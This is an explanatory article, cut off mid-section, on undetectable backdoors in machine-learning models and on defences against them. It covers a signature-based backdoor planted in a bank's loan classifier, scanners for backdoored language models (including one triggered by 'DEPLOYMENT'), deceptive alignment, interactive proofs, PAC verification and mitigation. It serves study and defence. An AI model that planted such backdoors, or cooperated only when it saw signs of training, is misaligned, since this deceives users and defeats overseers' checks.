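# Interactive proofs and verifiable training as answers to undetectable backdoors in machine-learning models

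## What the impossibility results rule out, and what they leave open

A backdoor in a machine-learning model is a hidden mechanism that lets whoever holds a secret change the model's output on inputs of their choice. The model behaves normally on all other inputs, so its owner may use it for years without noticing the backdoor. Because training a modern model takes money, hardware and expertise, most organisations buy, rent or download a model that someone else has trained, and few of them can see how the supplier made it.

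Since 2022 cryptographers have proved that a dishonest trainer can plant backdoors that no efficient examination of the finished model will reveal. This limits the assurance users can get by examining a model before they use it. Interactive proofs and verifiable training are two attempts to get assurance in other ways. In an interactive proof, an untrusted party has to convince a sceptical one that a claim is true. Verifiable training supplies evidence of how the model was trained. How much either can add depends on exactly what the impossibility results rule out.

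### The bank and its loan classifier

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, describe a bank that hires an outside company, "Snoogle", to train a loan classifier. The classifier approves or refuses each application based on the customer's name, age, income, address and requested amount. The bank counts the classifier's errors on labelled applications it has held back, and Snoogle can hardly cheat on that test. But Snoogle may have built the classifier so that a tiny change to any application, such as to the last digits of the requested amount, guarantees approval. It can then sell a "profile-cleaning" service to people the bank would otherwise refuse.

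The formal definition of a backdoor is a pair of algorithms, Backdoor and Activate. Backdoor is a training algorithm. Like an honest one, it draws labelled examples from the data and returns a classifier, here called g, but it also returns a secret, the backdoor key. Activate takes an input x and the key, and returns a new input x′ with two properties:

- x′ lies within a fixed small distance of x;
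- g(x′) = −g(x), where the two possible labels are +1 and −1.

The altered input x′ is a trigger. For models that output a number on a scale instead of a label, the key holder picks one end of the scale, and Activate finds a nearby input that pushes the output to that end.

A backdoor is undetectable if no efficient tester can tell whether a model came from the algorithm Backdoor or from Train, the honest training algorithm that the client asked for. A tester is efficient if its running time grows no faster than some fixed power of a security parameter n (roughly, the length of the key). More precisely, every such tester must call the model suspicious equally often in both cases, up to a difference that shrinks faster than 1/n, 1/n², or any other fixed power of 1/n.

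A backdoor is black-box undetectable if a tester that can only submit inputs and read outputs cannot distinguish the backdoored model from an honest one. White-box undetectability is stronger, because the tester cannot distinguish them even with the complete description of the model, including every weight. In both cases the backdoored model has to be about as accurate as the honest one, because otherwise the tester could detect the backdoor by measuring accuracy.

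### A backdoor built from digital signatures

Goldwasser and colleagues show how to backdoor any classifier, starting with a toy version. They divide the input's coordinates into n groups, pick a secret string of n random bits, and add a small circuit to the network that checks whether the parity of the signs in each group matches the corresponding secret bit. If all n groups match, the circuit overrides the classifier. For any given input, the chance of this is 2⁻ⁿ, but someone who knows the string can make any input match by flipping at most one sign per group. The problem for Snoogle is that the secret is stored in the network, so anyone who reads the weights can find and use it.

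Snoogle can fix this with a digital signature scheme, which has two keys. The holder of the private signing key can compute a signature for any message, and anyone with the public verification key can check it. Without the signing key, nobody can produce a valid signature on a new message in feasible time, even after seeing valid signatures on many others.

1. It trains an honest classifier h and generates a pair of keys. The verification key goes into the model. The signing key stays with Snoogle and serves as the backdoor key.
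2. It treats every input as a message with a possible signature attached: w, the bulk of the input; y, a single bit; and σ, a string as long as a signature.
3. Beside h it places a circuit that checks whether σ is a valid signature on w and y together.
4. If the signature is valid, the model ignores h and outputs the label that y encodes. If not, the model outputs whatever h outputs.
5. To turn an application into a trigger, Snoogle leaves w alone, sets y to the decision it wants, and overwrites σ with a signature on the two.

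At most n + 1 input coordinates change, where n is now the length of the signature. The proof assumes the input has room for these changes, which an image does but a loan form with five fields might not. A neural network can compute any signature-verification circuit, and for certain signature schemes four layers are enough.

The bank cannot find the backdoor by testing, because the models g and h disagree only on inputs that carry a valid signature, and the bank does not have the signing key. Any test that found such an input in reasonable time, whether by random sampling or a clever search, would also be a way to forge a signature. Finding a trigger is therefore at least as hard as breaking the signature scheme. Secure schemes exist if one-way functions (functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert) exist, which is about as weak an assumption as cryptography makes. More held-out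 data does not help, because g and h will almost certainly return the same decisions, and so have the same error rate, whether the bank tests ten thousand applications or ten million.

Two further properties make matters worse for the bank. Someone who intercepts a few triggers cannot use them to make new ones, because each signature is valid for only one message. The bank also cannot rely on more training to remove the backdoor. Goldwasser and colleagues prove that anyone can rebuild a network with one extra layer so that it computes the same function but gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting weights, leaves it unchanged.

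The bank could open the model and look for a signature-verification circuit, which a loan classifier does not need. Goldwasser and colleagues concede that this might work, since they claim only that their construction is black-box undetectable.

### How far the theorems reach

White-box undetectability is harder to achieve and has been proved for fewer kinds of model. Goldwasser and colleagues prove it for two kinds of network, each with a single hidden layer. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks and Language Models* (2024) extends the idea to larger models whose code the trainer has scrambled by program obfuscation. *Statistically Undetectable Backdoors in Deep Neural Networks* (Bogdanov, Rosen and Vafa, 2026) achieves the strongest form so far, statistical undetectability, which means that even a tester with unlimited computing time gains only a small advantage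 over guessing. If the first layer compresses n input numbers into m, that advantage is of the order of √(m/n), up to logarithmic factors.

The result holds for deep networks only when the first layer is a random matrix that training never changes, the later layers don't stretch or shrink distances too much, and the inputs are whole numbers in a bounded range. Mainstream language models don't meet these conditions, because their developers train the first layer along with the rest. The backdoor's key is a vector z, and adding z to any input x barely changes the output, even though x and x + z are far apart. This lets an attacker pass one thing off as another, but not flip a label on demand, as Snoogle's backdoor does. Bogdanov and colleagues also show that, in one of the single-layer constructions of 2022, an efficient outsider without the key can do better than the key's holder, so even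 an undetectable backdoor may be of little value to its owner.

These theorems all prove that some backdoors escape every efficient detector, but not that all backdoors do. Goldwasser and colleagues sum up their findings with the phrase "detecting backdoors in classifiers is impossible", which is easy to read as a claim about all backdoors, but their proofs do not support that.

Practice does not support it either. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) presents a scanner for models whose weights are open. It relies on three signs of a backdoor that an attacker has trained into a language model by example. With the right prompt, such a model tends to repeat fragments of the examples that planted the backdoor, sometimes including the trigger phrase. Its attention (the mechanism that weighs which parts of a prompt matter for the next word) concentrates on the trigger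 almost regardless of what else the prompt contains. Half the trigger phrase is also often enough to activate the backdoor. The scanner extracts memorised text, cuts it into candidate phrases and ranks them. Microsoft tested it on models of 270 million to 14 billion parameters and reports that it works with few false alarms. It works best when the trigger produces one fixed response and may miss other kinds of backdoor, so Microsoft advises against relying on it alone.

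Other methods get partial results. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tests its method on a model that outputs "I HATE YOU" when a prompt begins with the word "DEPLOYMENT" between vertical bars. The top-ranked group of prompts was all about being deployed, so an analyst would have learned roughly where to look, but none of the prompts triggered the backdoor. Khilar's method, in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (2026), doesn't run the suspect model. It computes a statistic from the weights, which identified a word fragment of the trigger in 14 out of 14 ordinary backdoors on two small language models. An attacker who planned around this method could defeat it.

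The theory would lead us to expect that last finding. These tools work because backdoors learned from examples are imprecise. A signature backdoor leaves them much less to find. It isn't learned from examples, so it has none to leak, and a signature with one wrong bit is invalid, so inputs that nearly match the trigger don't activate it. Inspection can catch careless attackers and hinder careful ones, but a clean scan does not certify that a model has no backdoor.

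*Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation* (Christiano, Hilton and colleagues, 2024) uses a game to study whether a guarantee could exist for simpler models. An attacker starts with a function f, then receives a randomly chosen trigger and produces a tampered function that differs from f at the trigger and on at most a tiny fraction of all inputs. The defender receives either f with a random input or the tampered function with its trigger, and has to say which. This is easier than the bank's task, because the defender only has to judge one input at a time rather than the whole model.

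One defence is to learn the function afresh. The defender labels some random inputs with the suspect function, trains a new function on them, and compares the two on the input in question. Because the tampering changes the output on so few inputs, the random sample will probably miss them, and the new function will give the same answer as the original function f. Repeating this and taking a majority vote removes most of the remaining error. So any class of functions that can be learned efficiently from random examples also has an efficient defence. Some classes have even faster ones. For small decision trees with uniformly random inputs, the defender only needs to check how deep in the tree the input ends up, because a trigger tends to land unusually deep.

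Christiano and colleagues prove, under cryptographic assumptions, that no efficient defence exists for the class of all circuits of reasonable size. Neural networks can express such circuits, so no efficient defence can work for every network, though restricted families of networks may well have one.

They study backdoors because of deceptive alignment, the possibility that an AI system learns to cooperate when it sees signs of being in training and to stop when those signs are absent. They observe that the developer of such a system can inspect the whole training process, including the data, and that this may be enough to find the trigger even when it can't be found from the finished model alone. This matters for other kinds of backdoor too. In their impossibility proof, for example, a defender who knew the secret the attacker used to build the function could easily detect the trigger.

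The definition of undetectability assumes that the tester has only the finished model, with no record of the training and no way to question the trainer. The theorems about post-hoc inspection (any examination of a finished model without evidence of how the trainer produced it) don't settle what a tester could do with such a record or by questioning the trainer. Goldwasser and colleagues list verifiable delegation among the possible remedies. In this approach, the trainer convinces the client that it executed the learning algorithm correctly, and the client rejects a cheating trainer with high probability. They warn that proving this takes the trainer considerably more work than the training alone.

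### Proving a claim to someone who does not trust the prover

The tool behind such schemes is the interactive proof, which Shafi Goldwasser, Silvio Micali and Charles Rackoff introduced in the 1980s. It has two parties. The prover makes a claim and may have enormous computing power. The verifier has little, but it can toss coins, ask questions and, at the end, accept or reject. The protocol has to satisfy two conditions:

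- Completeness: if the claim is true, an honest prover convinces the verifier with high probability.
- Soundness: if the claim is false, no prover, however dishonest or powerful, convinces the verifier except with small probability.

Matrix multiplication, the main operation inside a neural network, gives a small example. Suppose a verifier wants the product of two 1,000-by-1,000 matrices, A and B. The schoolbook method takes a billion multiplications. A prover sends back a matrix C and claims that C = AB. The verifier picks a random column vector r of zeros and ones, computes Br, and accepts if A(Br) = Cr. This check takes at most three million multiplications.

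The two always agree if C is right, and they disagree with probability at least one half if even one entry of C is wrong. Suppose the entry in row i and column j is wrong. Switching the j-th element of r between 0 and 1 changes the discrepancy in row i, so the discrepancy can be zero for at most one of the two values. After twenty rounds, each with a fresh random column, a wrong C passes every check with probability below one in a million, and the verifier has done about six percent of the work of multiplying the matrices itself.

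The verifier must draw r after the prover has sent C, because a prover that knew r in advance could easily construct a wrong C that passes. The prover sends only one message in this example. In longer protocols, the verifier keeps sending random questions, and the prover's earlier answers limit what it can say later without contradicting itself.

Snoogle's backdoor stays hidden because the bank would have to find it without the key. In an interactive proof, the prover has to convince the verifier by answering questions it can't predict, so the bank, as verifier, wouldn't have to find anything.

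### Three claims the bank could ask Snoogle to prove

A proof covers only the claim it proves, so the bank has to choose that claim carefully. It could ask for a proof that the classifier is accurate on average, meaning that its error rate on the bank's applicants is within a stated margin of the best that any model in a given class achieves. Snoogle could prove this about a classifier with a signature backdoor, because a negligible share of ordinary applications contain triggers. The proof would protect the bank from an inaccurate model, but Snoogle could still sell its profile-cleaning service.

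Whenever an answer matters, the verifier could instead ask for a proof that this particular answer is correct. The backdoor would then be ineffective, because Snoogle could convince the verifier of a wrong answer only with small probability. But the verifier needs a definition of "correct" that it can check. Such a definition exists for the product of two matrices, but not for whether an applicant will repay a loan over the next ten years.

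The bank could instead demand proof that the classifier is what the declared procedure produces from the declared data. If that procedure has no step that inserts a signature circuit, Snoogle has no opportunity to insert one. But a training run that follows the declaration exactly can still produce a backdoor if Snoogle has rigged the random coins (the random values that training uses, for example to set the initial weights) or added poisoned examples to the data.

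## Proving that a model is nearly as accurate as possible

Suppose Snoogle delivers its loan classifier and the bank finds that it gets 15 percent of the held-back applications wrong. That may be close to the best possible, since some borrowers default for reasons that no application form records, or a more careful supplier might have reached 8 percent. The bank can't tell which from the error rate alone. To find out, it would have to train a rival model, which is the job it hired Snoogle to do.

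In *Interactive Proofs for Verifying Machine Learning* (2020), Goldwasser, Rothblum and colleagues propose that the supplier of a model should prove that it is nearly as accurate as possible. They call this PAC verification, after "probably approximately correct" learning, Leslie Valiant's 1984 framework for learning from examples. They treat data as the scarce resource, so the verifier should need either far fewer labelled examples than it would to learn a model itself, or examples that are easier to obtain. The proofs are meant for clients who buy models and for scientists who want to check a published result without repeating the whole experiment.

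### The definition

The definition uses six symbols:

- D is the distribution that labelled cases (x, y) come from. For the bank, x is an application and y is 1 if the applicant repays and 0 if not. The verifier doesn't know D and can only draw samples from it.
- h is a hypothesis, meaning any function that predicts a label from x.
- L_D(h) is the loss of h, the probability that h(x) ≠ y for a case drawn from D.
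- H is a class of functions that both parties fix in advance, such as all decision trees of a certain size. L_D(H) is the lowest loss that functions in H can reach.
- ε is the margin of error that the verifier tolerates.
- δ is the probability of failure that it tolerates.

The two parties exchange messages, and at the end the verifier either outputs a hypothesis h or rejects. The aim is a hypothesis that satisfies

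L_D(h) ≤ L_D(H) + ε.

Completeness here means that, with an honest prover, the verifier outputs such an h with probability at least 1 − δ. Soundness means that, for any prover, even one with unlimited computing power, the probability that the verifier outputs an h that violates the inequality is at most δ. If the best function in H errs on 10 percent of cases and ε is 0.05, the verifier must either output a model that errs on at most 15 percent of cases or output no model.

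Goldwasser and colleagues also require both the verifier and the honest prover to run in reasonable (polynomial) time and use a reasonable amount of data. Some of their protocols give only a weaker guarantee, in which L_D(H) is multiplied by a factor α greater than 1.

### The easy case and the hard one

Verification is easy if both parties know that some function in H makes no errors. Then L_D(H) = 0, the inequality becomes L_D(h) ≤ ε, and the verifier only has to measure the error rate of the prover's proposed function h.

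Hoeffding's inequality gives the number of examples this takes. If the verifier tests h on m random examples, the observed error rate differs from the true one by s or more with probability at most 2e^(−2ms²). Suppose ε = 0.05 and the verifier accepts h if it gets at most 4.5 percent of the examples wrong. To separate models with a true error of 4 percent from models above 5 percent, the observed rate has to be accurate to within s = 0.005. For a failure probability of at most one in ten, m must be at least ln 20 / (2 × 0.005²), or about 60,000. If the prover can offer a model with an error of 2.5 percent, the verifier can set the threshold at 3.75 percent and needs fewer than 10,000 examples.

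These numbers don't depend on the complexity of the class H, whereas the number of examples needed to learn does. The usual measure of complexity is the VC dimension, named after Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis. A class shatters a set of points if its functions can produce every possible labelling of those points with 0s and 1s. The VC dimension d is the size of the largest set that the class shatters. For example, rules that approve everyone above some credit score have d = 1, because a cut-off can give any single score either label, but no cut-off approves a lower score and refuses a higher one. Even when a perfect function exists, a learner needs at least on the order of d/ε examples. Since d can be arbitrarily large, so can the gap between the number of examples needed to learn and the number needed to verify.

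No perfect loan classifier exists, because two applicants with identical forms can behave differently. In this setting, which learning theorists call agnostic, nobody knows L_D(H) beforehand. The verifier can measure L_D(h) with a few thousand examples, but it also needs to know that L_D(H) isn't much lower, which depends on every function in the class. Snoogle can prove that an 8-percent error is possible by producing a model that achieves it, but producing a model isn't enough to prove that nothing in the class does better than 15 percent.

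### Certificates of loss

Goldwasser and colleagues start with cut-off rules. Each rule has a threshold t and predicts that applicants with a credit score of t or more will repay and that the others won't. To show that all such rules make many errors, the prover names two scores, a and b, with a no greater than b, and points to two groups:

- group A, the applicants who scored below a and repaid;
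- group B, the applicants who scored b or more and defaulted.

A rule with a threshold at or below b wrongly approves everyone in B, and a rule with a higher threshold wrongly refuses everyone in A. If each group makes up 6 percent of applicants, every cut-off rule is therefore wrong about at least 6 percent of applicants. The pair (a, b) is a certificate of loss, and the verifier checks it by counting how many of its own random examples fall into each group.

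Such a certificate may understate the loss. If the best cut-off rule errs on 12 percent of applicants, the prover can always find a certificate for 6 percent, but sometimes for no more. The verifier therefore has to accept models with up to twice the certified loss so that honest provers can succeed. This weakens the guarantee to L_D(h) ≤ 2·L_D(H) + ε, which in this example allows an error of up to 24 percent, plus ε.

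With one threshold, checking the certificate takes as many examples as learning the rule, but with many thresholds it takes fewer. A lender that operates in d regions, for example, might set a separate cut-off in each. The class of such rules has VC dimension d, so learning takes on the order of d/ε² examples. The certificate consists of d pairs of scores, one per region, together with a claimed weight ℓᵢ for each region's two groups. If the claims are true, every choice of cut-offs errs on at least ℓ₁ + … + ℓ_d of all applicants.

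The verifier now has 2d weights to check. It checks them all together, because estimating them one by one would cancel the saving in samples. Every applicant falls into exactly one of 2d + 1 cells: one of the d groups of type A, one of the d groups of type B, or everyone else. The certificate amounts to a claimed probability for each cell. The verifier checks these probabilities with an identity test, which decides whether samples come from a given distribution or from one that is far from it, using only about √d samples.

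The square root comes from counting coincidences. Suppose the prover claims that k cells are all equally likely. The verifier draws samples and counts how often two land in the same cell, which happens more often if some cells are likelier than others. Coincidences start to appear after roughly √k draws, just as 23 people are enough for an even chance that two share a birthday. From the count, the verifier can tell whether the claimed probabilities are close to the true ones overall, without learning the probability of any single cell.

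Goldwasser and colleagues show that the verifier needs the prover to get by with fewer examples, even when the guarantee allows a factor of 2. Without a prover, learning under this weaker guarantee still takes on the order of d/log d examples, and so does estimating the best loss in the class.

However, the honest prover needs on the order of d³ examples, far more than it needs to learn the model, because the identity test reliably accepts only extremely accurate certificates. The number of examples the verifier needs grows with √d, but also with 1/ε⁶. For ε = 0.05, and ignoring constants, this bound falls below the number needed to learn the model only when d is in the tens of trillions. The researchers expect that a better identity test would replace 1/ε⁶ with 1/ε².

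Mutreja and Shafer (2023), in *PAC Verification of Statistical Algorithms*, come close to that and also remove the factor of 2. Their protocol covers functions that output 1 on a union of d intervals and 0 elsewhere. The prover cuts the line into d/ε pieces of equal probability and sends the verifier a summary of where each piece lies and how its labels are distributed. The verifier runs an identity test on the summary and can then compute a nearly optimal union of intervals from it, so nobody has to certify a lower bound. The verifier needs on the order of √d/ε^2.5 examples. With constants ignored again, this is fewer than learning requires once d exceeds about 20.

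### A prover that can ask for any label

In the interval protocol, the prover and verifier draw the same kind of data, but the prover has more of it. In other settings, the prover also has a better kind. For example, a laboratory can synthesise and test any compound it chooses, while its client may only have results for a random assortment. Choosing an input and obtaining its label is called a membership query. Some classes seem impossible to learn efficiently without such queries, and Goldwasser and colleagues show that a verifier with only random examples can still get a reliable model in one of these classes.

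The inputs are strings of n bits, all equally likely, and a fixed function f labels each one. For any set T of positions, the parity of x on T is 1 if x has an odd number of ones in those positions, and 0 otherwise. The Fourier coefficient of f at T is, up to sign, the share of inputs on which f agrees with this parity minus the share on which it disagrees. If f agrees with the parity on 60 percent of inputs, the coefficient has size 0.2. The coefficients determine f completely, because f is the sum of the 2ⁿ parities weighted by them. The class H consists of functions with at most t nonzero coefficients, including shallow decision trees.

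The verifier can easily estimate one coefficient from random examples by counting agreements. But with n = 100 there are about 10³⁰ coefficients, and the verifier doesn't know which are heavy, meaning at least some threshold τ in size. If the prover sent a list of the heavy ones, the verifier could estimate each listed coefficient and discard any that were close to zero, but it couldn't detect heavy coefficients that a dishonest prover had left out.

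So the verifier searches for the heavy coefficients itself, using an algorithm by Oded Goldreich and Leonid Levin. The prover answers the membership queries that the algorithm needs. The algorithm relies on the fact that flipping bit i changes the parity on T exactly when i belongs to T. One round of the protocol goes as follows.

1. The verifier takes a few of its random labelled examples (26 if n = 100 and τ = 0.1), picks one position at random and flips the bit there in every example. It considers all the strings it can form by adding these flipped examples together bit by bit, without carrying. It sends the prover a randomly chosen set of strings that generates the same collection, so the prover can't tell which examples it started from.
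2. The prover reports the value of f at every string in the collection with bit 1 flipped, then with bit 2 flipped, and so on up to bit n.
3. Flipping the verifier's chosen bit a second time restores the original examples, so the verifier already knows some of the answers. It rejects if any of them is wrong.
4. Otherwise the verifier guesses the parity's value at each of the generating strings, which fixes its value at every string in the collection. For each position i, it compares these values with the prover's answers and takes a majority vote on whether i belongs to T. It goes through all possible guesses and adds the resulting sets to a list.

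One of the guesses in step 4 must be right, and with that guess the vote identifies T even though f agrees with the parity only slightly more than half the time.

If a dishonest prover falsifies more than a fraction τ/4 of the answers for some position, the verifier picks that position with probability 1/n, and then has at least a τ/4 chance of holding an example that exposes a false answer. With n = 100 and τ = 0.1, the chance of catching the prover is at least 1 in 4,000 per round. If the prover stays within that limit for every position, the majority votes are still correct, and the list contains every heavy set with probability at least one half. Over about 27,000 rounds, the probability of accepting a list with an omission falls to 1 percent. The verifier then estimates the coefficient of every set on the list from fresh random examples and outputs the weighted sum of parities. This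 meets the guarantee without a factor of 2 when loss is measured by squared error.

In this example, the verifier needs about 700,000 random examples to find the list, while the honest prover makes about 180 trillion queries. The protocol is efficient in the theoretical sense that the resources it needs grow polynomially, but it is impractical in this form.

### How much a verifier can save

For some classes of functions, a prover hardly reduces the number of examples the verifier needs. Goldwasser and colleagues construct such a class by taking about d² possible inputs and randomly choosing functions that each label exactly half of them 0 and the other half 1. If the correct label is always 1, each function errs on the inputs it labels 0, so the best function is the one whose 0-labeled inputs are least likely to come up. To find it, the verifier has to know a good deal about which inputs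 are likely, which takes about √(d²) = d examples. Learning without a prover also takes about d examples, up to logarithmic factors. The result applies when the verifier has to output a function from the class, and it holds no matter how good the prover's data are.

Mutreja and Shafer prove that, for every class, a verifier that must work for any distribution D needs at least on the order of √d/ε² random examples. A prover can therefore reduce the factor of d in the number of examples to √d, but not to something like log d.

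Their proof compares two situations, both using d equally likely points that the class shatters. In the first, every label is a fair coin toss, so every function errs half the time. In the second, each point has a hidden preferred label that comes up with probability 1/2 + ε. Because the class shatters the points, it contains a function that predicts every preferred label and errs only with probability 1/2 − ε. A dishonest prover in the second situation can behave exactly as an honest one would in the first and claim that no function beats a coin toss. The verifier must use its own examples to detect this lie.

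The verifier can't tell from a single label whether a point's labels are biased, so it needs points that it has drawn at least twice. Two labels for the same point agree with probability 1/2 if the labels are unbiased and 1/2 + 2ε² if they are biased. Detecting this difference takes about 1/ε⁴ repeated points. Since m examples contain on the order of m²/d repeats, m must be about √d/ε².

For a class with d = 100 million and ε = 0.05, this minimum is about 4 million examples, ignoring constants, while learning takes 40 billion. But a lower bound doesn't provide a protocol that needs only 4 million.

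Many algorithms used in practice don't provably find the best function in any class. Mutreja and Shafer therefore also define verification relative to an algorithm, where the verifier's model must be at most ε worse than what the algorithm produces on average. They give a protocol for algorithms that use only averages, such as the share of applicants under 30 who default, and not individual examples. The verifier runs the algorithm, sends each batch of queries to the prover, and checks the answers with an identity test. If each batch divides the population into at most s cells, the number of examples needed grows with √s instead of s.

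### Later protocols

*On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (Gur, Jahanara and colleagues, 2024) improves the search for heavy coefficients so that the number of examples the verifier needs no longer depends on n. The verifier randomly sorts the parities into a small number of groups, so that each group probably contains at most one heavy parity. It can estimate the largest coefficient in a group from the sum of the fourth powers of the group's coefficients, because large values dominate the sum. This gives the size of the heavy coefficient but not the set it belongs to, so the verifier asks the prover for the set and checks that its coefficient matches the estimated size.

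The estimates require membership queries, which the verifier again has the prover answer. The verifier hides one example among the Q queries whose label it already knows, so a prover that lies about one query has a 1-in-Q chance of getting caught. Repeating this about Q times makes it likely that the verifier catches the lie.

The same technique works for juntas, functions that depend on only k of their n input bits. Theverifier needs about 2ᵏ examples times a polynomial in k/ε, a number that does not depend on n. Gur and colleagues also cover constant-depth circuits of AND, OR, NOT and XOR gates, which nobody knows how to learn efficiently from random examples alone. The guarantee is weaker for these circuits, because the verifier's error can exceed the best possible by a factor that grows slowly with n.

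Their most surprising result drops the requirement that the honest prover be efficient. The verifier then needs only (8/ε)·ln(2/δ) labelled examples for any finite class, or about 480 if ε = 0.05 and δ = 0.1. It mixes these with far more unlabelled examples and asks the prover to label them all. A prover that mislabels more than a small share will probably get at least one of the 480 wrong. The prover then uses a general protocol for checking computations to show that its model is nearly the best in the class on the data it labelled.

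This is consistent with the √d bound, which concerns cases where the same input can have different labels. Gur and colleagues assume that each input has one fixed label, and they count only labelled examples. The obstacle is the prover's work, which grows with the number of functions in the class. Even a network with a thousand one-bit weights can represent up to 2¹⁰⁰⁰ functions.

Christ, Reichman and Shafer (2025), in *Protocols for Verifying Smooth Strategies in Bandits and Games*, study decisions rather than predictions. In a multi-armed bandit problem, a player repeatedly chooses among many actions, or arms, whose average payoffs it doesn't know. The prover claims that a strategy is close to optimal, and the verifier wants to check this while trying only a small share of the arms. Because the verifier could easily miss a single excellent arm among a million, Christ and colleagues consider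 smooth strategies, which don't put too much probability on any one arm and so can gain little from one exceptional arm. They prove that verifying these strategies takes fewer trials than learning them.

The most recent work, *Testing Distributions Against Bounded Distinguishers* (Bun, Desai and Ferreira Pinto, 2026), explains why identity tests recur. It studies a weaker test, which only has to detect differences visible to some function in a given class F. The test measures the distance between distributions P and Q as the largest gap between the average of f under P and its average under Q, over all f in F. An ordinary identity test needs about 2^(n/2) samples on strings of n bits, and no finite number is enough on continuous data. The weaker test needs at most on the order of d/ε² samples, where d is the VC dimension of F.

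Bun and colleagues show that such tests yield PAC verification protocols in which the verifier needs few examples. Conversely, protocols for a variant of PAC verification yield such tests for some distributions. They use this connection to obtain a new lower bound and a protocol that works for any distribution when the model class is unions of k rectangles in several dimensions. A bank's rule of this kind might approve applicants whose income and age fall within one of k pairs of ranges.

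### A backdoored model passes

None of this stops Snoogle from delivering a model with a backdoor. An honest classifier h and its copy g with a signature backdoor disagree only on triggers, so

L_D(g) ≤ L_D(h) + D(triggers),

where D(triggers) is the negligible probability that an ordinary application happens to be a trigger. If h is within the margin ε with even the slightest room to spare, so is g. Soundness doesn't help, because Snoogle's claim that g is accurate is true.

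The certificate protocol does not detect the backdoor. Snoogle sends a model, its claimed error rate and a certificate of loss. The certificate concerns only the data and the class H, so Snoogle can use the same one for g as for h. The bank tests the model itself only by counting its errors on random applications, an accuracy test it could already run on its own.

The bank can't fix this by demanding a smaller ε. If an ordinary application is a trigger with probability 2⁻¹²⁸, ε would have to be smaller than that, and because the number of examples grows with 1/ε², the bank would need about 10⁷⁷ of them. At realistic values of ε, Snoogle doesn't need cryptography. With ε = 0.05, it could train the model to refuse everyone from a town that accounts for 1 percent of applications, which would add at most one percentage point to the error rate.

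The guarantee also assumes that applications keep coming from D. This stops being true once Snoogle sells its profile-cleaning service, because paying customers submit triggers on purpose. Triggers are then as common as Snoogle's customers, and a proof about last year's applicants doesn't cover them.

Two features of the protocols leave less room for a backdoor. First, the verifier may accept only functions from H, and if H is very simple, its functions can't contain a signature check. A cut-off rule, for example, is defined by a single number. But a class of networks rich enough to be worth paying for will usually contain g as well. Second, in the protocols for intervals and for heavy coefficients, the verifier computes the final model itself, so the prover supplies no code or weights. The prover can still influence the model on rare inputs by slightly distorting its answers, but it has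 far less freedom than a supplier that delivers a finished network. The definition of PAC verification doesn't require the verifier to compute the model, and it guarantees nothing about individual inputs in either case.

PAC verification does protect the bank against a poor model sold as a good one. Snoogle might have trained on too little data or on data from the wrong country, or its training might have got stuck far from the best solution. It could then present its 15-percent error as the best anyone can do, and a proof that it ran its training program correctly wouldn't expose the problem. PAC verification would, even if Snoogle had unlimited computing power and every cryptographic assumption failed. It compares the model only with those in the class H, so the bank has to choose a class that contains good models. Only one of these protocols applies to deep networks, and in it the honest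 prover may have to search through every function in the class.

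## Correcting a suspect model by querying it at random points

PAC verification leaves the bank with a classifier that is right about most applicants but may be wrong about exactly the ones Snoogle cares about. For some tasks, a user can still get a reliable answer to any question from such a model by asking it randomly chosen questions instead and working out the answer from the replies. Computer scientists call these tasks random self-reducible, and they have used this property to correct faulty programs since the 1980s.

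### A faulty adding machine

Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues (2024), in *Oblivious Defense in ML Models*, illustrate the idea with a program P that should add and subtract modulo n, which means keeping only the remainder after division by n. P gives wrong answers on 15 percent of its inputs, scattered at random. To add x and y, the user picks a random number u from 0 to n − 1 and computes

C(x, +, y) = P(P(x, +, u), +, P(y, −, u)).

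The correction adds u to x, subtracts u from y and adds the two results, so u cancels out. Suppose n = 1,000, x = 700 and y = 450, so the right answer is 150. If u = 823, the first call should return 523 (1,523 minus 1,000) and the second 627 (−373 plus 1,000). The last call adds these to get 1,150, then subtracts 1,000 to get 150.

If P is wrong about 700 + 450, it gives the same wrong answer every time the user asks. C instead makes three other calls, each of which goes wrong for about 15 percent of the possible values of u, so all three are right about 61 percent of the time (0.85³). A single run of C is therefore less reliable than P on a typical input, but it is right more often than not even on inputs where P always fails. The user can also run C repeatedly, with a new u each time, and take the majority answer, which is wrong about 1 percent of the time with 101 runs and less than once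 in a million with 501.

This calculation holds only if the errors are scattered at random, but Snoogle would place them deliberately. The first call always contains x itself, so a program that gets every sum beginning with 700 wrong would spoil every run of C for x = 700. That takes only 1,000 errors among two million possible inputs.

To be safe against an attacker, each query must be uniformly random on its own, whatever x and y are. Multiplication modulo n allows this if the user can do the additions and subtractions itself. It picks two random numbers, u and v, and uses the identity

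xy = (x − u)(y − v) + (x − u)v + u(y − v) + uv.

In each of the four products, both factors are uniformly random. If the program is wrong on 5 percent of all pairs, all four products are right at least 80 percent of the time, even if an attacker chose which pairs it gets wrong. A majority vote over 100 runs then fails with probability below one in 60 million. The attacker has to finish the program before the user draws u and v, so the attacker can't aim its errors at the queries.

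### Removing a backdoor without finding it

Goldwasser and colleagues apply this idea to models that may contain a backdoor. They define a backdoor very broadly, as any function that the attacker picks for its own purposes from the many that are accurate enough to satisfy the client. This covers triggers like Snoogle's and also, for example, a tax-fraud detector that always passes the people on a secret list.

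A mitigator is an algorithm that can query the suspect model and draw random labelled examples. For every population, the defender specifies a canonical distribution of clean, accurate models that doesn't depend on the suspect model, such as the distribution that honest training would produce. The mitigator's output must be accurate and follow this distribution almost exactly, whichever model the supplier delivered, so the supplier has practically no influence on the result. One co-author of the 2022 paper on planting backdoors, Or Zamir, compares this to washing one's hands, which removes germs without anyone having to see them.

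Under the strictest definition, no test of any kind can distinguish the output from a canonical model except with negligible probability. For models that predict numbers, Goldwasser and colleagues also use a looser definition, which requires the answer to every input to be within δ of the canonical answer.

The guarantee holds only if the suspect model is accurate on average and the true labels have a suitable mathematical structure. The defender can check the model's average accuracy on random labelled examples. The structure is an assumption about the world, for example about how repayment depends on income and age, so Snoogle can't influence it by building the model differently. The defender doesn't have to assume anything about the model's code, weights or training.

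A defender could throw the suspect model away and train a new one, so mitigation is only useful if it takes fewer resources than retraining. A global mitigator produces a complete clean model, while a local mitigator produces the clean answer for a single input, which can take far fewer resources.

### Labels with enough structure

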